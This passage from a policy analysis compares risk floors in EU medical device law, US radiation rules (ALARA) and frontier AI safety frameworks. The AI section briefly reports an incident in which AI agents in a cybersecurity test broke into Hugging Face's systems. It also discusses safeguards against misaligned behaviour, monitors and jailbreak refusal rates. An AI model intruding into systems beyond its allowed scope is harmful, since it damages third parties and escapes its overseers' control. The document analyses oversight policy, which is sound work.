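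Taken literally, however, "ratio" gives the opposite answer. There are about 6.9 million successful treatments for each injury at medium sensitivity and about 7.4 million at high sensitivity. The ratio improves because injuries fall by 6%, while three failures are a negligible share of 100 million treatments. A manufacturer that maximised the ratio would therefore choose the setting that is worse for patients, and would sacrifice more benefit to prevent each further injury as injuries became rarer. Elsewhere, the annex refers to risks "weighed against the benefits to the patient", which fits the sensible reading, where the manufacturer compares the harm prevented with the benefit lost.

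The annex also puts safe design ahead of protective measures such as alarms, and both ahead of warnings and training. If kink-resistant tubing would prevent the blockages, the manufacturer should use it before adjusting the alarm.

### Where the headroom went

On paper, the Regulation removed the freedom a floor would give manufacturers to leave a risk unreduced, or let it rise again, as long as it stayed negligible. The pump's manufacturer must make a free software correction that prevents one injury a year and does not affect treatment, however safe the pump already is. It must also manage risk throughout the device's life, so returning from medium to low sensitivity to save money on sensors would breach the duty.

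But a manufacturer can regain some discretion by arguing that reducing a risk would also reduce the device's benefit. Suppose it wants to keep the alarm at low sensitivity. It could estimate that medium sensitivity would prevent seven injuries a year but cause treatment to fail in eight more patients because of false alarms. Nobody could detect eight extra failures among 100 million infusions, so the decision would depend on the manufacturer's model of how interruptions affect patients. Making this argument is still harder than relying on an exemption for negligible risks, because the manufacturer has to name the benefit that patients would lose and a certifier can challenge the estimate.

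There is a bigger loophole if assessors consider the pump's total benefit instead of the benefit that the next safety measure would remove. The pump helps nearly 100 million patients and injures about 22 at low sensitivity, so its benefits plainly outweigh its risks. That meets the separate requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable, but it does not excuse the manufacturer from preventing seven more injuries. If a certifier accepts the overall balance as sufficient, the manufacturer of a very useful device may be able to leave more risk in place than a floor at one in a million would allow.

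The "state of the art", which the Regulation requires manufacturers to take into account, can also bring cost back into decisions about reducing risk. A recital to the sister regulation on diagnostic tests links "as far as possible" to the state of the art in medicine and does not mention economics. But in practice the state of the art depends partly on what companies have been able to sell at a profit. It also rises as they improve their products, which is the same ratchet effect that Fingleton criticised in nuclear regulation.

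Benefit can serve as a stopping point here because the patient usually both bears the risk and gets the benefit. Legislators used a different test for products under the Regulation that have no medical purpose, such as cosmetic fillers. These products must pose no risk, or no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. The neighbours of a chemical plant would have even more reason to object if benefit limited their protection, because most of that benefit would go to the plant's owners and customers.

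It is unknown whether removing the exemption made devices safer. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission reports that the Regulation is strengthening device safety, though at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". But the Regulation also introduced stricter requirements for clinical evidence and closer oversight of certifiers, and the Commission does not separate their effects from that of the duty to reduce negligible risks. A useful test would compare manufacturers' risk files for similar devices before and after 2012, to see whether they added controls for hazards they had previously discarded. Neither the consensus paper nor the memorandum includes such a comparison.

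### The 2019 standard and the proposed revision

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 still requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no acceptable levels, according to SIST (2020), the Slovenian standards body. When a European amendment followed in 2021, the Regulation itself already set the point at which the duty to reduce risk stops, and a manufacturer's own criteria cannot override it.

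In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation and expected the changes to save more than €3 billion a year. Its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would change parts of Annex I on subjects such as nanomaterials, human tissue and labelling, but not the general requirements on risk. The proposal would therefore not restore an exemption for negligible risks or a cost test.

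The proposal would reduce scrutiny instead. Some software and reusable surgical instruments would move to lower risk classes, notified bodies would check low- and medium-risk devices less, and manufacturers would update their safety reports less often. As with ONR's Regulatory Focus Levels, the duty would stay the same, with less checking of whether manufacturers met it. Less frequent updates could delay the discovery that a hazard is more common than the manufacturer estimated.

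The text may still change. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that national delegations questioned new powers for the Commission to amend annexes, "including requirements", without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Committee members supported simpler rules but insisted that patient safety standards must not fall, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report.

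## United States radiation rules: below regulatory concern in 1990 and the end of ALARA proposed in 2026

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, declared that some radiation doses were too small to regulate. Congress revoked this exemption two years later, whereas device manufacturers had relied on the similar European exemption for years before legislators removed it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a new, higher dose below which no further reduction would be required, and an end to the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA).

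### ALARA and Appendix I

"As low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is the American counterpart of ALARP for radiation, and it applies to hospitals as well as power stations. In the Federal Register (1990), the NRC defined it as "making every reasonable effort" to keep exposures as far below the dose limits as is practical, given the state of technology and the costs and benefits of improvements. The limits are 5 rem (50 mSv) a year for a worker and 100 millirem (1 mSv) a year for a member of the public. The definition does not mention gross disproportion, so as written it implies a multiplier k of 1 in the headroom model.

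For power reactors, the NRC expressed part of the duty in numbers. Appendix I to Part 50 of its regulations sets design objectives for the radioactive gas and liquid that a reactor releases in normal operation. The designer calculates the dose to a hypothetical neighbour whose diet and time near the plant give the highest exposure, as the NRC explains in the preamble to its 2026 proposal. The objectives for that person's whole-body dose are 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases. Each plant's licence contains operating conditions based on these objectives.

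Even if a reactor already meets the objectives, Appendix I requires its designers to keep adding proven treatment equipment, such as filters, as long as it reduces the dose to people within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per person-rem. (A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a millirem to each of 1,000 people.)

### Below regulatory concern

The NRC published its policy statement, *Below Regulatory Concern*, on 3 July 1990. It wanted consistent grounds for exempting four kinds of practice from some or all of its controls:

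- releasing land and buildings with traces of radioactivity for unrestricted use
- selling consumer products that contain a little radioactive material
- sending very low-level waste to ordinary disposal sites
- recycling slightly contaminated equipment and materials

The statement itself exempted nothing. The NRC would grant each exemption through a new regulation or a licensing decision, with public comment unless a general exemption already existed. It had already exempted smoke detectors, and it planned to review old exemptions against the new criteria.

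The NRC assumed 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 rem, the same rate as Britain's 5% per sievert. The table uses this rate to convert the NRC's dose criteria into risk.

| What the criterion covers | Yearly dose | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average dose to the most exposed group | 10 millirem | 5 in a million for each person |
| The same, for widely distributed products and materials | 1 millirem | 0.5 in a million for each person |
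| Combined dose to everyone exposed to one practice | 1,000 person-rem | 0.5 deaths |
| Individual dose too small to include in the combined dose | Below 0.1 millirem | Below 0.05 in a million for each person |

Ten millirem is 0.1 mSv, the level ONR proposed in 2026 as its Regulatory Focus Level for people living near nuclear sites. The NRC chose 10 millirem by comparison with natural radiation. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more than people in Washington, and a return flight across the country adds about 5. Few people consider these differences in dose when deciding where to live or whether to fly, so the NRC concluded that people accept differences of 5 to 10 millirem. This argument, like HSE's for its lower line, leaves out how cheaply a company could reduce the dose.

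In its Federal Register notice, the NRC used the linear no-threshold model, as British regulators do, and did not claim that these doses were harmless. It said only that further regulation to reduce such small risks was unwarranted. Once a practice met the conditions of its exemption, the licensee "would no longer be required to apply the ALARA principle" to it. The two commissioners who wrote separate opinions, James Curtiss and Chairman Kenneth Carr, both called this a floor to ALARA, meaning a level below which the duty itself stopped. The duty would continue until the material left the licensee's control, after which its new owner would have no duty to the NRC to reduce the dose.

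The criterion for combined dose limited the total across everyone exposed, which HSE's one in a million does not do. A practice that gave each person 1 millirem would fail the criterion if it exposed more than a million people, because their combined dose would exceed 1,000 person-rem, even though each person's risk was only 0.5 in a million.

But the NRC weakened this protection by leaving individual doses below 0.1 millirem out of the combined dose. Suppose a product gave 0.09 millirem a year to each of 250 million Americans, roughly the population in 1990. The combined dose would be 22,500 person-rem a year, or about 11 deaths a year on the NRC's own assumption, but under the policy it could count as zero. The NRC argued that estimates of such tiny doses are too uncertain to add up. That uncertainty is real, but zero is probably a worse estimate of each dose.

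The NRC could also exempt a practice that exceeded the criteria if the doses were still small, further reductions were neither easy nor significant, and the combined dose was ALARA.

### Fifteen exemptions at once

The criteria applied to one practice at a time, so a person's total dose depended on how many practices the NRC exempted. Ten practices that each gave the same person 10 millirem would together reach the public limit of 100. Carr thought this highly improbable, but the possibility led the NRC to set the criterion for widespread products at 1 millirem until it had more experience. The NRC also promised to define practices broadly, to watch for people exposed to several of them, and to stop companies from diluting or dividing material to qualify for an exemption. The European railway method goes further, at least as written, because it caps the sum of the risks that experts set aside.

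Curtiss supported the policy but objected to the figure of 1,000 person-rem, preferring 100. The higher figure was ten times the level recommended by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and about ten times the combined public dose from the releases of all operating American reactors in 1986. He calculated that if the NRC exempted fifteen practices at that level, it should expect 5 to 10 additional health effects a year.

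Carr replied that a United Nations scientific committee considered such calculations reasonable only for combined doses of about 10,000 person-rem or more. The committee had said that for a few hundred person-rem, the most likely outcome was no deaths. This is true of a single practice, but it doesn't answer Curtiss. If deaths occur independently and the expected number is m, the chance that nobody dies is e⁻ᵐ. One practice at 1,000 person-rem has an m of 0.5, so there is a 61% chance of no deaths in a given year. Fifteen such practices together have an m of 7.5, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,800.

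Carr also pointed to products that the NRC had already exempted. Smoke detectors gave the public 800 person-rem a year, watches with tritium paint 1,200, and lantern mantles containing thorium 8,600. At the risk per rem that the NRC assumed, the mantles would cause about four deaths a year. Carr used these doses as a benchmark for what the public found acceptable, although probably few lantern buyers knew about the thorium.

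These products also differ in their benefits. A smoke detector may prevent far more deaths than its radiation causes, but this is less plausible for a luminous watch. Yet the NRC decided not to assess whether a practice had a net benefit to society, because it considered this a social judgement outside its expertise. It reserved the right to refuse exemptions for some practices, such as putting radioactive material in children's products. Curtiss wanted it to keep a general power to refuse pointless exposures, however small.

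Carr acknowledged that the NRC had not decided whether to count decommissioning, the cleaning up of old nuclear sites, as one practice or as a separate practice at each site. If a hundred sites were each allowed the full 1,000 person-rem, the policy would allow 50 expected deaths a year instead of 0.5.

### The states and Congress

Some states wanted to decide for themselves which waste could go to ordinary landfills. They feared that federal exemptions would undermine their efforts to build new disposal sites for low-level waste. The NRC insisted on uniform standards, so a state could not have required a licensed site for waste that the NRC had exempted. Curtiss found it "incongruous" to call a risk too small for federal concern and then dictate how states treat it.

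Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let states regulate the disposal of exempted waste. One would also extend this power to local governments, according to a letter from the NRC (1990) to the chairman of the House interior committee. Senator John Glenn also questioned the policy, and the NRC (1991) replied to him in writing the following January.

Public campaigners objected to both the risk and the motive. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group published a booklet called *Below Regulatory Concern, But Radioactive and Carcinogenic*. Casten reports in an encyclopedia entry, *Below Regulatory Concern*, that critics saw a financial decision presented as a health policy, and that the industry expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Critics could also cite the NRC's own statement, in which the NRC noted that two other federal agencies, which regulate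 chemicals, food and drugs, had treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as insignificant. By comparison, ten millirem a year for 70 years carries a lifetime risk of 350 in a million.

Congress ended the dispute in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. It revoked the 1990 statement and a 1986 statement on waste, and confirmed that states could regulate the disposal of low-level waste that the NRC exempted. Specific exemptions already in the regulations, including the one for smoke detectors, remained in force, but the NRC no longer had a general dose below which ALARA did not apply.

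### Executive Order 14300

President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". A licensee that kept doses below such a limit would have no duty to reduce them further.

The NRC published its response on 15 July 2026 as a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The NRC rejected a system based wholly on determinate limits because there is no scientific consensus that a dose exists below which radiation cannot cause cancer. According to a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites, any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a year that workers may receive. Cells can repair damaged DNA, but the NRC found no evidence that the repair is complete at low doses. It also found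 no alternative to the linear model that had consensus support and was ready for regulatory use.

The NRC kept the model and blamed the way people apply ALARA. In its view, the word "reasonably" no longer limits what licensees do. Those who fear enforcement action adopt any available measure, and the duty has "often been applied without a reasonable stopping point". It cites as evidence companies' own benchmarks for spending to avoid a dose, which vary widely and generally far exceed the value the NRC recommends. This resembles the ratchet that Fingleton described in Britain.

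As recently as 2021, the NRC defended ALARA against similar complaints. It refused three petitions to abandon the linear model and explained that licensees need only take reasonable measures, not achieve the lowest possible dose. The NRC still thinks this explanation is correct. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it considered merely restating the explanation but decided that this would not settle the matter.

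### What the graded approach would require

The NRC would remove the term ALARA from its regulations and guidance and instead require a "graded approach to dose management", in which licensees add protective measures as expected doses pass fixed thresholds. The table lists the main tiers and the risk to workers, calculated using Britain's figure of 4% per sievert. The two tiers for public doses up to 100 millirem would appear in guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

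| Person and expected yearly dose | Yearly risk of death | What the licensee would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, any dose | Proportional to dose | Radiation surveys, controlled access, safe storage, signs and labels |
| Worker, above 100 millirem | Above 40 in a million | Training as well |
| Worker, above 500 millirem | Above 200 in a million | Monitoring of that worker's dose as well |
| Worker, above 5,000 millirem | Above 2,000 in a million | Special authorisation, such as a planned extension of up to 10,000 in one year and 25,000 over five |
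| Public, below 25 millirem | Below 12.5 in a million | Existing controls, with no analysis of further reductions |
| Public, 25 to 100 millirem | 12.5 to 50 in a million | A comparison of the cost and benefit of further reductions |
| Public, above 100 millirem | Above 50 in a million | Prior NRC approval, case by case |

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that licensees would no longer have to keep doses below 5 rem as low as reasonably achievable. This would be the main change for most workers, since the requirements for training and monitoring already exist.

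The NRC would still encourage a cost test through guidance. Its recommended value is $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, or about $10 million per death prevented, assuming 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. A licensee could decline to use a robot or a shield that cost more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoided.

The proposed definition would, however, change the purpose of the duty. Licensees would take the extra measures "to provide reasonable assurance that the applicable regulatory limit is not exceeded". The NRC says that reducing public doses below the limit is not in itself necessary for health and safety, and only keeps a margin. Licensees may also propose alternatives to the method of compliance in the guidance. A company whose doses were reliably far below the limit could therefore argue that it had met its whole duty, even if it had refused a measure that passed the cost test.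 If the NRC accepted this, the company's headroom would be L − r, as it is under a ceiling with no continuous duty.

### The line at 25 millirem

Even if every licensee followed the guidance, the floor for public doses would be 25 millirem a year, which is 2.5 times the main criterion of 1990 and 25 times the one for widespread products. The NRC does not pair this floor with a limit on combined dose. But the source would stay under licence, whereas the 1990 policy would have let material leave regulation.

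Suppose direct radiation from a waste store gives each of 1,000 neighbours 20 millirem a year, and a wall costing $20,000 a year would halve it. The wall would avoid 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000, so ALARA would favour building it. Under the proposed guidance, the operator would not need to do this calculation. If the dose were 30 millirem, the operator would have to do it, and the wall's benefit would easily exceed its cost. The operator could also let a dose of 5 millirem rise to 24 without having to do any analysis under the guidance.

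The NRC defends the floor on the grounds that licensees usually calculate public doses for a largely hypothetical person, such as one whose diet and habits give the highest exposure. If that person's dose is 20 millirem and the average neighbour receives 2, the wall avoids only 1 person-rem, worth $5,200, and the operator should reject it even without the floor. This is a good reason to expect the floor to sacrifice little worthwhile protection at an ordinary site. The argument is weaker where thousands of people receive close to the calculated dose.

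The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Below 25, a licensee would only have to collect and keep yearly records. A licensee that exceeded 25 would have to report this and consider improvements that justify their cost. If there were none, it could propose a higher constraint. The Environmental Protection Agency once reviewed air emissions from 412 licensed facilities and found most below 1 millirem and none above 10. On those figures, facilities were already within the old constraint, and the change would mainly give them more room.

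The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save the industry $9.53 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an additional 1,800 person-rem or so a year, which would cause roughly one death a year, would cancel that saving. If licensees merely stop doing paperwork, doses will hardly change and the rule will be worthwhile on this measure. If they let doses rise by much of what the rule newly allows, the added harm could easily outweigh the saving.

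### The Idaho report and the critics

Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, had argued for a much higher floor in July 2025. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), the laboratory would keep the workers' limit at 5,000 millirem and abolish ALARA below it. It would also raise the public limit from 100 to 500 millirem, and later consider raising the workers' limit to 10,000. It argues that studies have consistently failed to find statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem when people receive the dose slowly, so spending money to reduce smaller doses has no demonstrable benefit.

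That argument depends on how much harm the studies could have detected. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a group of 10,000 people would have about 2,000 such deaths on average. Chance would commonly move that figure by 40 in either direction. If everyone in the group received 5,000 millirem in total, the linear model would predict about 20 extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. A study that finds no increase is therefore consistent with both no harm and the harm the model predicts. In 2023, a much larger study of French, British and American nuclear workers found that deaths from solid cancer rose with dose at low dose rates, although it could not fully account for smoking.

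The Idaho paper calls the science unsettled, so setting a floor at 5,000 millirem is a large risk. On the linear model, a worker at that dose has a yearly risk of 1 in 500, twice the most that HSE considers tolerable. A member of the public at 500 millirem has a risk of 1 in 4,000, two and a half times HSE's limit for the public. Few people now come near the American limits. In 2023, the average dose among Department of Energy workers with any measurable exposure was 50 millirem. The Idaho paper credits ALARA for such low exposures, and without it those workers' employers could let the average rise by 4,950 millirem.

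Some supporters of nuclear power think the NRC's proposal does too little. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits*, a commentary in Reason magazine, criticizes the NRC for keeping the linear model, rejecting determinate limits and offering only "piddling" savings. An expert group convened by the American Nuclear Society had wanted less change than the NRC proposed. It advised regulators to leave the scientific dispute alone and apply ALARA as its inventors had intended, by balancing cost and benefit.

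Three health physicists, including Emily Caffrey of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, proposed a "de minimis" threshold for regulation, to be set through a transparent process. That would revive the central idea of the 1990 policy. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), Caffrey later called ALARA "a fair idea" but said that people disagree about what is reasonable.

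Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants to keep ALARA because, for all its faults, it has kept exposures very low. He also points out that the NRC's own model implies that low doses do harm. The NRC said in a press release that retaining ALARA can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit", but this does not easily answer Lyman's objection, because the model the NRC has kept predicts harm that nobody could measure reliably. On the NRC's figures, 25 millirem a year for life would add about 875 fatal cancers among a million people, of whom some 200,000 would die of cancer anyway.

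The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August 2026. Trump's order called for final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. If the NRC adopts the rule, it could take effect in early 2027, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. ALARA remains a legal requirement until a final rule takes effect.

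## Frontier AI safety frameworks: what is owed below a capability threshold

Under the NRC's proposed rule, licensees would add protective measures as radiation doses pass fixed levels. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have a similar arrangement, but they measure what a model can do instead of the harm it is likely to cause. Each company writes its own framework that lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. The company has to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but may owe very little for a model below it.

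### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three capability areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. The table shows what High means in each area. "Misaligned" behaviour goes against what the model's developers intend.

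| Area | What a model at High can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Strong security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
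| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security for the model |

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development in all three areas until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 text does not specify those safeguards.

Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below preset cutoffs, the group may conclude that the model is below the High capability level and "recommend no further action". An earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI removed them because they played no part in its decisions.

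The region below High therefore works much like HSE's broadly acceptable region, except that a British employer whose risks are below one in a million must still by law take every reasonably practicable measure. OpenAI describes no such general duty below High. It says its other safety work covers many smaller harms, but the framework's own safeguards begin at High. In the headroom model's terms, the threshold is a floor on the duty, though OpenAI imposed that duty on itself.

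OpenAI still has to analyse models that fall below its High capability threshold. It tests every frontier model it plans to release and repeats the assessment after a significant change in how people can use the model. It treats each test result as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But a smaller model derived from one already found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly.

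OpenAI applies another floor before any testing. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The risk must also be measurable. If it isn't, OpenAI may put the capability in a research category, where the company mostly promises further study. This is awkward as a safety rule, because a risk that nobody can yet measure may still be large.

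### Headroom below High

HSE chose one in a million because people do not worry about a risk that small. OpenAI set its thresholds by asking when a model would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, so a model below those thresholds could still cause considerable harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, gives an idea of how much a model below the High threshold may still be able to do. It sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. A model in the lowest tier may still give "material technical assistance" to active cyber operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include campaigns affecting multiple organisations and advice that helps attackers keep a campaign going for longer, and victims are unlikely to consider the resulting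 harm negligible.

Suppose 1,000 criminals a year use a model to attack companies, and the model raises each one's chance of succeeding in a serious attack by 0.15 percentage points. If each of the resulting 1.5 extra attacks a year does £10 million of damage, the yearly cost is £15 million. If the threshold for High corresponds to an increase of 0.2 percentage points, the model is below it. A monitoring system that costs £1 million a year would prevent half of the extra attacks, saving £7.5 million. The continuous duty would require the developer to install it, even without any weighting towards safety, but a framework whose safeguards start at High would not.

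The developer then offers the model for free, and the number of criminals using it doubles. The model now causes three extra attacks a year. A model exactly at the High threshold, used by the original 1,000 criminals, would cause only two. The developer has raised the risk above that level without making the model more capable, so it has crossed no capability threshold. A risk limit would have covered this form of behavioural offsetting.

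OpenAI partly guards against this by reassessing a model when changed conditions mean its earlier reports no longer apply. Its examples of such changes are releasing the model's internal parameters, letting users retrain it and adding significant features, but they don't include an increase in the number of users.

### Where OpenAI stops above the threshold

Crossing a threshold doesn't create a continuous duty either. OpenAI must adopt safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group recommends release if it is confident that they do. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. Nobody has to show that a further safeguard would cost too much, whereas a British employer would have to.

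The group also considers the risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

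This has some logic, because if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a costly safeguard on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks. A cost test would also give that safeguard less weight, but a cheap safeguard would still be worthwhile if it prevented a few attacks. OpenAI's standard also loosens when the rest of the industry's standards fall, whereas HSE tightened its objectives for radiation workers in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen.

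### What the 2026 ratings started and ended

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The rating added safeguards that OpenAI might not have owed if it had waited for proof. This precaution is similar to ONR's instruction to take a pessimistic view of a plant that only just meets a target.

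OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model to receive it. During expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

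Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating meant halting development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one. It paused certain training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

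Astra's Critical rating triggered duties for OpenAI. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and this finding ended the main duty. One piece of evidence was a test of attempts to get around Astra's cyber restrictions, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% must be handled by other protections, such as software that scans requests and monitors that can stop the model. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. These are substantial measures, but OpenAI did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why reducing it further would have been impracticable.

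An incident in July is better evidence of the harm that a floor can allow. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Below that level, the framework required strong security during development, but it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for large-scale internal use. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards on its released products to the agents in the test. It later tested the safeguards those products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

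OpenAI had some reason for the difference. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need a version that rarely refuses requests. But this doesn't explain weak isolation or monitoring, since testers can isolate and monitor a model closely while still letting it attempt the task. OpenAI strengthened both after the incident, which suggests that stronger measures were practicable before it.

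Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a similar approach, but under its third version the company also publishes risk reports. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5, and released both. A developer can let risk rise in this way without crossing any threshold. The ratings also don't establish whether Anthropic would still have a duty to take an easy measure that reduced the risk further. A continuous duty to reduce risk would require that measure even when the risk was "very low".

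### Acceptable risk under the European code

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does this, and also serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires.

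The document covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that might help someone kill 200 people in one attack would be within its scope but below the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework. HSE's criterion for societal risk also starts at 50 deaths, though HSE attached a frequency to it. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, but its tiers describe abilities and give no acceptable probability.

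If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures have brought it down. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may continue development and release the model. It must document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It also monitors the model after release, but here too the duty to reduce risk stops once the risk is acceptable.

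European device manufacturers lost this freedom under the 2017 Regulation. For AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act instead calls for measures that are "proportionate to the risks". An AI developer that had shown a risk was acceptable could therefore refuse the kind of no-cost software correction that the infusion pump's maker has to adopt.

The code requires a safety margin, which reduces the headroom. In the example of the 1,000 criminals, the threshold was an increase of 0.2 percentage points in each one's chance of success. With a margin of 0.05, the developer would have to act at 0.15, so the model in that example would no longer be exempt. The margin compensates for measurement errors and for abilities that testers have not yet discovered, but it only moves the stopping point. The developer would still not have to act on a model at 0.14, even though the £1 million monitoring system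 would prevent £7 million of damage a year.

Some risks have no usable threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Most of its tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, are also provisional. A developer probably could not show that it had reached the floor for a risk without first defining an acceptable level.

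The code also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. For example, the developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators. This saves analysis and checking where a new model differs little from an old one, but whether it is safe depends on which model serves as the reference. If a developer compared each model with the one before, ten models that each increased the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. Comparing all ten with the original would reveal the increase.

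### Exemptions by size

Some AI laws exempt models or developers without first assessing how dangerous they are. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Act, as passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. The special duties do not apply below these thresholds, but other laws still do.

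Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using training compute only as a first filter. They call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. It is commonly approximated as six times the number of a model's adjustable parameters times the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion fragments, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The second model is probably somewhat more capable, but not by enough to justify extra safety duties for it alone.

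A fixed compute threshold may also exempt increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. If the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year, the exemption will come to cover capabilities that lawmakers had expected to regulate. OpenAI says its own framework does not depend on these legal compute thresholds, so the company may have to test a model that the law exempts.

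Revenue is a weaker guide to risk than compute, and HSE disregards it when deciding what a firm must do. The argument for a revenue threshold is that compliance takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If paperwork and outside advice cost £2 million a year, a developer earning £500 million spends 0.4% of its revenue on them, and one earning £5 million spends 40%. The smaller company might give up, leaving fewer competitors. But if its model can cause the same harm, the public needs the same protection. Exempting the small developer from publishing a detailed framework would save it most of that cost but still require it to take cheap precautions.

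### The case for a floor

The best reason for having some floor is probably that time for detailed evaluation is short. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for the first stage of its new independent assessments. The assessors may receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, and may speak to the engineers. One of them, METR, will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

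Assessments this thorough take time. If each one occupied one organisation for three months, the four organisations could complete sixteen a year. OpenAI alone might use all sixteen on variants of a few models if every variant needed its own assessment. The assessors would probably prevent more harm by spending that time on the most capable system in training.

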